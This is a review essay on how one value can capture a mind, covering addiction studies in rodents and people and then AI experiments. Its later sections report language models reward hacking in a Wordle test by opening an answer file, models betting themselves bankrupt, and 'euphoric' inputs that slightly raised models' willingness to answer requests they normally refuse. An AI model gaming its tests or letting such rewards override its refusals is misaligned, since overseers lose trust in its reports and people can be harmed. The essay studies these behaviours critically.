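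The choice also depends on the drug. Lenoir, Cantin and colleagues (2013), in *Extended Heroin Access Increases Heroin Choices Over a Potent Nondrug Alternative*, found that the share of rats preferring heroin to saccharin rose from 11% to 51% as their past heroin use increased. The share preferring cocaine stayed at about 15%, even after heavy use. Pascoli and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which some rats endured foot shocks for cocaine even when sugar was on offer. The drug thus displaces an attractive alternative for a minority of animals on cocaine and perhaps half of those with a long history of heroin use.

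These results show that an animal pressing a lever in a bare box is a poor model of capture. One value may drive nearly all of the animal's behavior because it has crowded out the others, or because the box gives the animal no way to act on them. Researchers testing whether one value dominates an AI system face the same problem, and would need to give the system a good opportunity to act on its other values.

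### How close the animals come to capture

One sign of capture is that a value keeps overriding others as the penalty for pursuing it increases. The mice that kept pressing despite shocks partly showed this sign, but the shock stayed at one level, so nobody knows how much more they would have tolerated. Olds's rats all eventually stopped crossing the grid.

Another sign is that planning and other abilities come to serve the value. Olds trained rats to run a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run took more than 100 seconds. On the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds, before they had received any stimulation that day, so they must have remembered the goal and the way to it. The experiment shows that animals can pursue stimulation skilfully, but not that stimulation has taken over abilities they would otherwise have used for something else, because hungry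 rats learned the same maze for food at least as quickly.

The evidence on persistence is also mixed. In the 2015 study, mice that had gone 30 days without stimulation went back to pressing the lever vigorously, although it now turned on only the cue light. Rossi and colleagues' mice, however, gave up within a session when their lever stopped working. They had just learned that it no longer worked, whereas the mice in the 2015 study had spent a month away from their lever, with no chance to learn that it had changed. The value they had learned may simply have stayed the same during that time.

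It is hardest to tell whether the strength of the drive no longer matches the benefit, because nobody knows what a mouse gets from having its dopamine neurons stimulated. Mice held the lever for shorter and shorter periods, which suggests that the stimulation gave them little pleasure. That fits the theory of incentive sensitization, but Rossi and colleagues could not rule out that the pleasure came later, or when the stimulation ended.

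### Compulsion or a high value

A mouse that accepts shocks for cocaine might be acting compulsively, or it might just like cocaine very much. If the mice that persevered did so because they valued the reward more, they should also have been willing to work harder for it. Both of the Geneva group's studies tested this before the shocks began, by raising the number of presses required for each reward until the mice gave up. The mice that later persevered gave up at about the same point as the others. Yang and colleagues found the same. Neither group found a difference in pain sensitivity between mice that kept stimulating themselves and mice that stopped.

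This counts against the idea that persevering mice valued the reward more from the start, but it does not show that they acted against their preferences. Two people may want a job equally and work equally hard for it, while only one will accept a dangerous commute. The mice may likewise have differed in how much the shock mattered to them, as the superior colliculus experiment suggests.

Researchers also do not know why some mice persevere and others do not. Swissinfo notes that the mice in the group's later work on stimulation were genetically identical, which suggests that their environment or early experience makes the difference. In the 2015 study, mice that later persevered had begun to press the lever impatiently in the five seconds before each stimulation. They had not done so at first, so their vulnerability may have developed during training. Yang and colleagues found that their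 persevering mice had also taken more stimulation during training than the others, but the Geneva group found no such difference.

Lüscher and colleagues give two explanations of compulsion. In the first, the animal pursues its goal too strongly, probably because the orbitofrontal cortex has too much influence. In the second, drug-seeking has become a habit that the prefrontal cortex can no longer restrain. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (Lipton, Gonzales and Citri, 2019) links the inner part of the dorsal striatum to pursuing goals and the outer part to habits. Inactivating the outer part stops rats from seeking cocaine cues when they are punished for it, which supports the habit explanation. The Geneva experiments support the first explanation. Lüscher and colleagues suggest that both may be right. Excessive pursuit of a goal would explain why animals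 keep taking a drug that is in front of them, and habit would explain why they keep looking for a drug that is absent.

Researchers can tell whether an animal is pressing a lever from habit or in pursuit of a goal by making the reward less attractive, for instance by letting the animal have its fill. If it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Researchers have no equally good test of whether an animal would rather not want the reward, but one of Ainslie's pigeon experiments suggests a design. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked a key that stopped a small, tempting reward from becoming available later. Researchers could take mice that press a lever for stimulation despite shocks and let them choose, some time before each session, between a box with the lever and one without it. If a mouse regularly chose the box without the lever but pressed through shocks when placed in the other,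 it would be hard to describe it as simply valuing the stimulation more than it minded the pain.

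## Studies of people

People with addictions often say they want to stop, something a mouse pressing a lever can't report. Researchers can also follow people for decades to see whether they stop. Human studies can therefore show how completely a drug takes over a person's life, and for how long.

Most people who try a drug other than nicotine never become addicted to it. Estimates from a large American survey, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, suggest that 21% of people who use cocaine become dependent on it at some point in their lives, compared with 23% for alcohol, 9% for cannabis and 68% for nicotine. Researchers disagree about what has happened to those who do become dependent.

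### A disease that weakens control

*Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Volkow, Koob and McLellan, 2016) describes addiction as a three-stage cycle. During a binge, the drug raises dopamine sharply, and the brain learns to release dopamine at the sight of whatever came before the drug, such as a room or a friend. When the drug wears off, the brain's stress systems become overactive and the user feels miserable. Craving follows, and the prefrontal regions that support planning and self-control no longer work well enough to hold it back. The paper uses this cycle to explain why people who sincerely decide to stop can fail to do so.

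They also report that drugs raise dopamine much less in people with addictions than in people who have never used them. The reward system becomes less sensitive both to the drug and to other rewards, so relationships and activities lose their appeal. This resembles the version of Redish's model in which one value captures a mind partly because the other values weaken. Volkow (2019) adds in *The neuroscience of drug reward and addiction* that the brain changes behind this behaviour can last for months or years after someone stops taking the drug, although treatment can help.

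Much of the human evidence comes from brain scans that compare people with and without addictions at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the differences caused the addiction. *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, which defends the disease view, concedes this and acknowledges that many of the same differences appear in other psychiatric disorders. It relies on animal experiments to show cause and effect. It also accepts that most people with addictions can choose well much of the time. In this version of the disease view, addiction makes harmful choices more likely, sometimes with fatal results, but does not remove control.

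Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "disease". Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, argues that similar brain changes occur whenever someone pursues a goal repeatedly and intensely, and compares addiction to falling in love. Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, accepts that addicts' brains may work abnormally, but argues that this impairs them only in certain circumstances. Levy's point matters more for capture because it implies that changing someone's circumstances could free them even if their brain stayed the same.

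### Choices that look good one day at a time

Heyman (2013) argues in *Addiction and Choice* that addicts use drugs voluntarily, though not wisely. People who quit often say they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud or stop embarrassing their families. Money and fear of the law also matter, but people don't recover from a disease like Alzheimer's for such reasons.

Heyman explains the bad choices partly by hyperbolic discounting, as Ainslie does, and partly by "melioration", which means choosing whatever is best now without considering how it changes later options. Suppose a sober day is worth 10 to someone and a day on the drug is worth 12, but each day on the drug makes each of the next ten days worse by 0.5. Using the drug always makes today better by 2, but makes the next ten days worse by a total of 5. Someone who uses it every day ends up with days worth 7. If they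 stop, their first sober day is worth only 5, and their days don't get better than 7 until the sixth.

Ordinary choice can therefore produce a persistent and harmful pattern without any damage to the brain. But the example doesn't explain why some people look only one day ahead, and weakened prefrontal regions might be one reason. Heyman objected in 2013 that no published study had shown that drug-induced brain changes cause compulsive use. The Geneva group has since found that changing activity in one circuit changes whether a mouse keeps pressing a lever despite shocks, though this doesn't show that the same is true in people.

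### What drug use does for the user

In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) asks why people keep using drugs despite severe and obvious harm to themselves. She suggests that some do so partly because being an addict has become their identity. Their daily routine and many of their friendships revolve around the drug. Members of any group tend to behave as the group expects, especially if they value belonging to it, and people expect addicts to use drugs self-destructively.

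Pickard's evidence comes mainly from people who quit. The psychologist Robert West asked long-term smokers who had stopped that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half called themselves ex-smokers, and half of those were still not smoking six months later. Everyone who had called themselves a smoker had relapsed. The study was informal, and people who were finding it easy to quit may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers. Pickard says that later, larger studies support the link between identity and quitting, but she calls the research preliminary. The claim that an addict's identity keeps them using goes beyond this evidence, and she presents it as a possibility.

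If she is right, the drug has become these people's way of satisfying their wish for friends and a place in the world, so several of their values now support the drug use. This would make the addiction harder to quit, but it would also mean that offering them another way to belong could weaken it. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, also argue that people use drugs for reasons, and point to patients who stop but still struggle to build rewarding lives at work and in relationships.

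### Habit, compulsion or distress

People often use drugs to escape distress. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, compares this explanation with two others. On the habit account, drug cues trigger drug-seeking directly, without the person considering how much they now value the drug. On the compulsion account, the habit has become so rigid that even direct experience of harm doesn't weaken it.

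Hogarth found 11 tests that made a reward less attractive to see whether drug users were acting from habit. In eight, drug users or more dependent users adjusted their choices as much as their comparison group did. In the other three they adjusted less, but they had also learned the rules of the task less well, so they may have been inattentive rather than acting from habit. Four of nine tests using a different kind of task favoured the habit account.

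To assess compulsion, Hogarth examined 15 animal studies that measured both persistence under shock and how much the animals valued the drug. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted more also valued the drug more, for example by working harder for it. The Geneva group's mice did not fit this pattern, since those that persisted had worked no harder than the others beforehand. Counting studies gives small and large ones the same weight, and a study can miss a real difference. Even so, the count makes it risky to infer compulsion just because an animal or a person puts up with punishment.

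The evidence for the role of distress includes an experiment in which smokers chose between points for tobacco and points for food. After the smokers had smoked as much as they wanted, the researchers put some in a good mood and others in a bad one. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as expected after smoking. Those whose mood got worse chose it more. Hogarth concludes that distress temporarily raises the value people expect from a drug above that of their job, health and family.

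This explains some addictions better than others. Bad moods increase the motivation to use drugs most in people who have psychiatric symptoms or who say they use drugs to cope. Many studies have found no link between this effect and how dependent people are. Heinz and colleagues also object to Hogarth's sharp division between habits and goals, because the brain areas that support both overlap.

A study of 127 students who drank bears on how completely addiction captures a person's choices. Students with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder valued alcohol more, choosing it over food more often, but delaying the alcohol or increasing the food reward reduced their choice of alcohol as much as it did for students with fewer symptoms. However, students with drinking problems may not be typical of people with severe addictions, and the delays and food rewards in the experiment were small.

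### How many people recover

Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, used the American survey to estimate how long dependence lasts. Researchers had interviewed more than 42,000 people for the survey, most of whom were not in treatment. The table shows the share of people once dependent who had recovered, meaning they had not met the criteria for dependence for at least a year.

| Drug | Years until half had recovered | Recovered after 10 years | Recovered after 15 years |
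|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 79% | 89% |
| Marijuana | 6 | 69% | 81% |
| Alcohol | 16 | 40% | 49% |
| Cigarettes | 30 | 20% | 28% |

A simple equation fits these figures well. For cocaine it is:

share recovered = 0.98 × (1 − e<sup>−0.17 × years</sup>)

After ten years this gives 0.98 × (1 − 0.183), or about 80%, close to the 79% in the table. The equation implies that roughly 16% of people still dependent recover each year, however long they have been dependent.

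This is hard to reconcile with Redish's original model, in which every dose makes the drug more valuable. Long-term users should then find it harder to quit, and the yearly recovery rate should fall. But the drug might become harder to quit over time while jobs and children gave people more reason to do so, and these effects could cancel out. Circumstances do seem to matter, since half of white cocaine users had recovered by about year 3, compared with year 8 for African American users.

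Recovery in this sense also requires little improvement. Someone who drops from three symptoms to two counts as recovered, as does someone now dependent on a different drug. Heyman argues that most people do not just switch drugs, because dependence on illegal drugs of any kind falls steeply with age.

### Patients and the general population

Studies of patients give a much bleaker picture. Only 16% of currently dependent people in the survey were in treatment, and people in treatment more often have other psychiatric disorders. Heyman thinks the two kinds of study sample different parts of a single range from quick recovery to lifelong addiction. Until the mid-1970s almost all research was on patients, so the idea that addicts rarely recover was based on the people least likely to recover.

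*Addiction as a brain disease revised* draws a different conclusion from the same contrast, which is that many apparent recoveries in population surveys may be of people who were never clearly addicted or who had forgotten their symptoms. It cites a study in which researchers asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol, so a truthful answer couldn't change from yes to no. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men who met the criteria the first time met them again, compared with only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men in a community sample.

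Stricter criteria for alcohol disorders lower the recovery rate. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* used data from an earlier American survey, in which 24.9% of people had met the usual criteria at some time and 9.9% had in the past year. Of those who had ever had a disorder, (24.9 − 9.9)/24.9, or 60%, had recovered. With criteria meant to pick out only genuine disorders, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%, and the recovery rate was 37%. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* reports a similar rate, 39%, for Swedish men followed for 40 years.

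Surveys may also miss the people who are worst off, such as those in prison. Heyman calculated that if the surveys had missed one addict for every four they counted, and none of the missed addicts had recovered, a recovery rate of 80% would fall to 64%. For the true rate to be as low as 20%, the surveys would have had to miss three addicts for every one they counted. These omissions therefore can't explain most of the recovery from illegal drugs in these surveys, though doubtful diagnoses might explain more of it.

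Opioids are the main exception. The analysis of recovery times left them out. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* reports that fewer than 30% of surviving opioid addicts are stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years. Opioid addicts also die at about 15 times the rate of the general population. But long follow-up studies have mostly recruited patients, so these figures may be too pessimistic for opioid users as a whole.

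### Soldiers returning from Vietnam

The best-known exception to this bleak picture of opioids is Lee Robins's study of American soldiers who had returned from the Vietnam War. The army had drafted many of them by lot, so they were closer to a random sample of healthy young men than patients are. According to Heyman, 95% of those who had been dependent on opiates in Vietnam were in remission a year later, 88% after three years and 96% after 24 years. Urine or hair tests supported their reports.

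Only 6% of the dependent soldiers had been in treatment. Nearly 70% of those treated relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12% of the rest. A researcher who recruited only from clinics would have concluded that most dependent soldiers relapse, but these figures imply that at least 84% of the whole group did not. The higher relapse rate among treated soldiers does not show that treatment did harm, since those who sought it may have been the most severely addicted.

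Robins had used standard criteria for dependence, but some critics objected that soldiers who recovered so easily had never really been addicted. If recovery proves that someone was never addicted, no evidence could show that addicts recover. A better objection is that the soldiers left the war, their suppliers and the places where they had used the drug all at once, and few addicts experience such a complete change. The study shows that a strong opiate habit can end when a person's surroundings change, but not which part of the change ended it.

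### Paying people to abstain

In contingency management, clinics give patients vouchers or other rewards for staying off a drug, as confirmed by urine tests. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* accepts that this works and that it shows patients' choices still respond to incentives. Both sides of the debate over whether addiction is a brain disease therefore agree that addicts are not indifferent to the alternatives to the drug.

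A voucher can succeed where the threat of losing a job or a family has failed. The voucher arrives soon after each clean test, whereas the harm from any single dose is delayed and uncertain. Ainslie and Heyman would both expect the immediate reward to have more influence, even if it is worth much less.

The effect may not outlast the payments. Heyman compared eight groups of treated patients, including one that had received vouchers, and found that the share in remission generally rose from one follow-up to the next. This suggests that people who recover mostly stay recovered. The comparison doesn't show how much the vouchers contributed, because groups that received none improved too.

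### Raising dopamine in Parkinson's patients

Giving Parkinson's patients drugs like pramipexole comes close to strengthening a single reward signal in a human mind. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* proposes studying these patients to learn about addiction, since much of what researchers know about the circuits involved comes from animals.

Callesen and colleagues report pathological gambling in up to 8% of these patients, at least five times the rate in the general population. Others shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, so the total with some compulsion is higher. But most people who take the drugs don't become pathological gamblers. Which behavior the drugs amplify may depend on the person's existing interests, and the man who became addicted to slot machines had played cards for decades.

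The comparison with the general population can't separate the effects of the drug from those of the disease. Following the same patient through a change in treatment is more informative. If the drug only increases the pull of gambling, as a rise in kappa would in Zhang and colleagues' model, the gambling should stop once the drug has left the body. If the drug has led the patient to learn to value gambling more, the gambling should continue until losses reverse that learning.

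The card player's quick recovery fits a temporary increase in pull. Callesen and colleagues' patient, who kept gambling when his dose was much lower, fits a lasting learned value. But both men's treatment allows other explanations, so these two cases can't show which account is right.

These drugs are also a crude way to increase a single signal. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* notes recent evidence that dopamine does different things depending on the place, time and situation. A pill that stimulates receptors throughout the brain for hours could affect learning, motivation and movement together.

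### Brain damage that ended an addiction

If one circuit controlled an addiction, destroying it should end the addiction without changing the person's other values. Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with smokers who had brain damage, mostly from natural causes such as strokes. They focused on the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that helps people sense the state of their bodies. Of the 19 smokers with damage to the insula, 13 quit, compared with 19 of the 50 with damage elsewhere (NIH, 2007).

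That difference could have been chance, but a clearer one appeared when the researchers asked how people had quit. They counted an addiction as disrupted only if the person had stopped within a day of the injury, had found it easy, had never started again and had felt no urge to smoke since. Twelve of the 19 smokers with insula damage met all these conditions, but only 4 of the other 50 did. One man said his body had forgotten the urge to smoke. The people who lost their addiction after insula damage reported no loss of appetite or pleasure in eating.

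Across all the smokers, 63% of those with insula damage lost their addiction, compared with 8% of the others, so smokers with the damage were about eight times as likely to lose it. This is a large difference, but it rests on a few patients and on what they remembered about quitting. The NIH release quotes Nora Volkow as saying that insula damage made smokers 136 times more likely to lose their addiction, but that figure is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities, and it was calculated only for people who quit.

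Four people lost their addiction without damage to the insula, so the insula can't be the only place where damage has this effect. In *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) looked for what injuries that end addiction have in common. They studied 129 people who were smoking daily when they suffered brain damage. Afterwards, 69 kept smoking and 34 lost their addiction.

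NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2022) reports that the brain injuries that ended addiction were not all in the same place. The researchers therefore used scans of other people to work out which regions each injured spot is normally connected to. The injuries that ended addiction had a different pattern of connections from the rest, centred on the insula and two regions in the middle of the frontal lobes. Parts of the pattern also held for people who drank alcohol.

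These results suggest that smoking depends on a network that damage can disrupt at several points. They don't show that the network exists to serve the addiction, or that it stores the value of smoking. Damage could stop a person from smoking by disabling something the behavior requires, even if that part of the brain doesn't direct the behavior. The maps also show how the regions are connected in other people, not in the injured smokers. PsyPost's *Active smokers quit smoking after suffering injuries* reports that the study did not account for how well people functioned after their injury or whether they were around cigarettes. A controlled trial of a treatment that targeted the network would provide better evidence.

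Bechara's patients are unusual because they lost one strong motive while their desire for food seemed to remain. This is better evidence that the motives in a human mind can be partly separate than any study of ordinary quitters, who usually have other reasons to quit.

### Acts that persist with little reward

In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a person may wash their hands until they injure their skin, while consciously wanting to stop. Resisting the urge makes them more and more anxious. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* treats this as the model case of compulsion and contrasts it with drug use, which people don't always want to stop and which often changes when their options change.

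Compulsive handwashing can take up much of someone's day without giving them anything they would call a benefit. A behaviour can therefore dominate a person's life without the person valuing it highly, so how people spend their time is unreliable evidence of what they value.

Compulsions do share some features with addiction, though. Washing relieves anxiety for a while, much as a drug may relieve the distress that Hogarth describes. Ersche adds that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder hoard things, which can be rewarding in itself. Lipton and colleagues report that people with the disorder rely more on habits than others do, but note that similar behaviour in mice usually comes from genetic changes rather than from repeated training with rewards. Similar persistent behaviour can have different origins, and a theory based on reward might explain only some of them.

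### The unwilling addict

Someone who washes their hands against their will resembles the unwilling addict that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1971. This addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it. They want to act on the desire to abstain, but the desire for the drug is stronger, so they take it. Frankfurt contrasted this person with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad to have it.

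Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts are both captured, because the drug determines what they do, but only the willing addict endorses the value that captured him. The people Volkow and colleagues describe, who sincerely mean to stop but can't follow through, are close to the unwilling addict. Someone who treasures an identity as an addict, as in Pickard's account, may be closer to the willing one.

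Real people are often harder to classify. Hogarth's distressed drinker may prefer alcohol tonight and sobriety tomorrow, and be equally sincere both times. Frankfurt's addict has both desires at once and sides with one even while giving in to the other. We may not be able to distinguish these cases from what people say, since someone can tell a doctor they want to quit because the doctor expects it.

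Addicts' attempts to limit their own future choices are better evidence of whether they want to be addicted. A drinker who takes disulfiram accepts that alcohol will make them ill, because they want to act on a desire to abstain that is usually too weak. The woman who begged for limits on her access to her brain stimulator was doing much the same. A willing addict would have no reason to do either, and might well resist treatment as skillfully as an unwilling addict could pursue recovery.

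## Tests of how artificial agents behave

Researchers can run an artificial agent thousands of times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a person's life. Several groups have done this and described the behaviour they saw as addiction or something like it, though in most of these experiments the behaviour also has a simpler explanation.

### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Snake on an 8-by-8 grid. The player steers a constantly moving snake, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. Eating an ordinary seed earned 20 points and made the snake one segment longer. Eating a second item, the "drug", earned k times as many points and added u segments, so it gave a larger immediate reward but made the rest of the game harder.

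The agents used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. Behzadan and colleagues counted an agent as addicted if it valued taking the drug more than the alternative, even though the drug left it in a worse position.

An agent can meet this definition of addiction without making a mistake. Suppose the drug gives 120 points and leads to a position worth 100, while a seed gives 20 points and leads to a position worth 150. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, taking the drug is worth 120 + 0.9 × 100 = 210, and taking the seed is worth 20 + 0.9 × 150 = 155. An agent that takes the drug meets the definition, but it has made the better choice.

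The study was meant to extend Redish's model, but it left out the dopamine surge the drug causes, so the drug in the game is only a larger ordinary reward.

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would be enough to produce addiction:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀

Here γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length, which was 4. The right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60, so k must be above 55. The experiment meant to meet this condition used k = 6, which makes the left-hand side about 5.6. A second condition requires u to exceed k, so that seeds are the better diet over a whole game. To meet both, a single drug would have to add at least 56 segments, and the snake would fill 60 of the 64 squares after one bite. Agents might still overeat the drug at lower values of k, but the experiment can't confirm the derivation.

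The results don't look much like addiction either. Agents trained with a worthless drug scored higher than agents trained with a rewarding one. Those trained with the rewarding drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. They also ate about as many drugs when each was worth 120 points and added eight segments as when each was worth 30 and added four. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy, and that more exploration during training would fix this.

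### Cheating that repeats

Language models can now cheat in ways that look more deliberate. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games that detect cheating automatically. In their version of Wordle, a model has a limited number of attempts to guess a five-letter word. It also has access to simulated files, one of which contains the answer, and the software records a hack whenever the model opens that file.

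Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played 20 runs of ten games, remembering the earlier games in that run. They often needed several games to find the file. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again, and Roth and colleagues conclude that hacking is "addictive".

But by then the model has also found where the answer is, so it can go straight there, and opening files doesn't use up a guess. Before the first hack, it has to search files that may contain nothing useful. In one reasoning trace, Gemini refers to a file it decrypted in the previous game and considers whether the same approach will work again.

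Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in the ten-game runs. They opened the answer file every time the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it themselves, even if it was in the folder where they started. Knowing the location was enough to make them cheat, without any earlier hack.

Differences between runs could add to the effect. Suppose a model hacks in 90% of games in half of its runs, and never hacks in the other half. Its overall rate is 45%, but its rate in games that follow a hack in the same run is 90%, because hacks occur only in the first half of the runs. Hacking would then seem to lead to more hacking even if it had no effect on the model.

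Roth and colleagues also treat the repetition as evidence that models cheat on purpose, which is more plausible. But the Wordle prompt had no rule against using the files, so a model could deliberately reuse the answer without considering it cheating.

Researchers could separate the effect of experience from the effect of knowledge by comparing two groups of models. One group would have opened the file in an earlier game, while the other would only have read a note saying where it was. If the first group cheated more in later games, the experience of cheating would have an effect beyond that of the information.

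### Betting on a losing machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and make no claim about craving. The latest version, from 2026, tests six language models, all much less capable than today's best. Each model starts with $100 and plays a slot machine that pays three times the bet 30% of the time. The average return on a dollar is 90 cents (0.3 × $3), so the best strategy is not to play.

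In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, and all six went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets. The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5 to 72% of games where they chose the amount. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest rate.

Lee and colleagues tested whether larger bets explained this by running a control with three of the models. In one group of games the bet was fixed at a set amount, and in the other the model could bet anything up to that amount. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the amount. GPT-4o-mini, for example, risked bankruptcy mainly by continuing to play. When it could bet up to $70, it bet only $15 to $20 on average but played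 for 17 to 20 rounds. The gap remained when both groups had wagered the same total, so total spending doesn't fully explain it.

A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time.

| What the model could choose | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Only whether to play, at $70 a round | 2% |
| One stake of up to $70, which it then had to keep | 5% |
| A new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
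| A new stake of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models go bankrupt because they can choose a new bet after a loss, which is when gamblers chase their losses. The large jump in the third row supports this. But a player who loses $70 out of $100 cannot cover the next fixed stake with the remaining $30, so being able to lower the bet is partly what allows the player to continue. In a similar comparison, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 6% to 82%, but it had bet in only 56 of the 100 games with a fixed stake, so some of the difference comes from whether it gambled at all.

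The study measures loss chasing directly by the rise in the share of its balance that a model bets after a loss. When models could choose their bet size, this share rose by 58% after a single loss, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. Some of that rise comes from the smaller balance rather than a larger bet. If a player with $100 bets $10, loses, and bets $10 again, the share goes from 10% to 11.1%, a rise of 11%. With a constant bet of $37, the rise would be 59%. A model that bets large amounts can therefore seem to chase losses without raising its bets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss.

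### Goals that move

Lee and colleagues then gave the same six models a choice between stopping and three losing gambles with different levels of risk. Prompts that asked the model to set its own profit target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. With these prompts, the models chose the riskiest gamble more often, although on average it lost exactly as much as the safest one. They also raised their target during play in almost half of the games, compared with 11–17% without the prompt. Telling the models to maximise their reward did not increase bankruptcy.

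Of these results, this one most resembles a pattern familiar to clinicians, in which a gambler raises the target whenever it comes within reach. But human gambling problems develop over months or years, whereas these models started each game with no history of gambling. The study doesn't test whether playing makes a model more inclined to play again. Telling a model to maximise expected value (the average result over many plays) narrowed the gap between free and fixed bets in every model that had one, which suggests that poor reasoning about a losing game explains part of the behaviour.

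The models might also be imitating gamblers described in their training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues showed some models an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. The test is weak, however, because the training data probably already contained a great deal about gambling, and one more example might add little.

### Changing the bet from inside

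Two of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, have public weights, so Lee and colleagues could examine their internal activity at the moment of each bet. They could use this activity to predict how aggressively the model would bet, but only weakly: the prediction accounted for 7% to 27% of the variation, depending on the model and the game. When they pushed the activity in the direction that the prediction relied on, the bet did not change.

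They had more success with a direction built from the models' betting. They took the average internal state in the boldest quarter of rounds and subtracted the average in the most cautious quarter, after adjusting for the balance and the stage of the game. Adding this direction made the models bet more, and removing it cut the share of the balance they bet by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in LLaMA. Random directions of the same size had less effect.

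The added direction works much like kappa in Zhang and colleagues' model, but it may only represent "bet a lot". Lee and colleagues also applied it to whichever six layers gave the largest effect, which probably makes it look stronger than it would elsewhere. On Gemma, directions from one game changed behaviour as expected in seven of ten tests, many of which used a different game. The researchers had set a target of eight in advance. Nothing in the study suggests that the direction grows stronger as a model gambles.

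### Inputs that models prefer to almost anything

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues came closer to making a drug for language models. Their "euphorics" are images, texts and other inputs that a model prefers to nearly everything else. The researchers first asked models to choose between pairs of experiences, and used the answers to score each experience.

Researchers make a euphoric image by starting with random noise, calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's preference score, and repeatedly adjusting every pixel in the direction that raises it. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026) reports that one model's score for an image rose from about −2 to +4.5 over 500 steps, passing the score of the best natural image at around step 75. The models describe kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces in images where people see only coloured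 static.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to write text descriptions that a model would prefer. One description lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* notes that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to a cure for cancer.

A euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another, so euphorics seem to exploit the peculiarities of a single network. Cocaine, by contrast, acts on a reward system that people share with rats.

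The claim of addiction rests mainly on a test of repeated choice. A model saw four options but wasn't told what each led to. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to "dysphoric" images, which the researchers had designed to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior".

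The test shows that the models had a preference and could learn how to satisfy it, but this is not enough to show addiction. Most of Lenoir and colleagues' rats repeatedly chose saccharin over cocaine, though saccharin is not considered the more addictive of the two. The models also gave up nothing except other images. They had no other work to neglect and faced no penalty for their choices, so the experiment has the same weakness as those that put a rat in a bare box with a lever.

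### What models would trade for a euphoric

Other tests did make models choose between euphorics and something else. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. This choice is hard to interpret because the model only compares two descriptions, and nothing happens as a result.

Tests that used euphorics to tempt models into answering unsafe requests are more informative. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models became more willing to answer requests they would normally refuse if they could expect more exposure to euphorics. The effect was small. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the promise of a euphoric image usually raised compliance by no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 5.

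The small effect roughly fits Grietzer's example of the mathematician, since the models were already disposed to refuse and a strong new attraction mostly did not change that. The models might also have doubted the promise, or cared less about the image than their rankings implied.

In tests, euphorics caused no meaningful decline in the models' general knowledge, mathematics, programming, conversation or ability to follow instructions. This makes it less likely that the images merely confuse the models. The tests don't show whether a model would neglect a task to see another image, as the woman with the brain stimulator neglected her family.

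### Preference without pleasure

Critics have focused on whether these experiments measure anything like pleasure. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that Ren and colleagues put transcripts of conversations into a model's context as if the model had taken part in them, then asked which one had made it happier or less sad. A model could answer consistently without feeling anything, by judging which conversation was better or by working out what a helpful assistant would feel.

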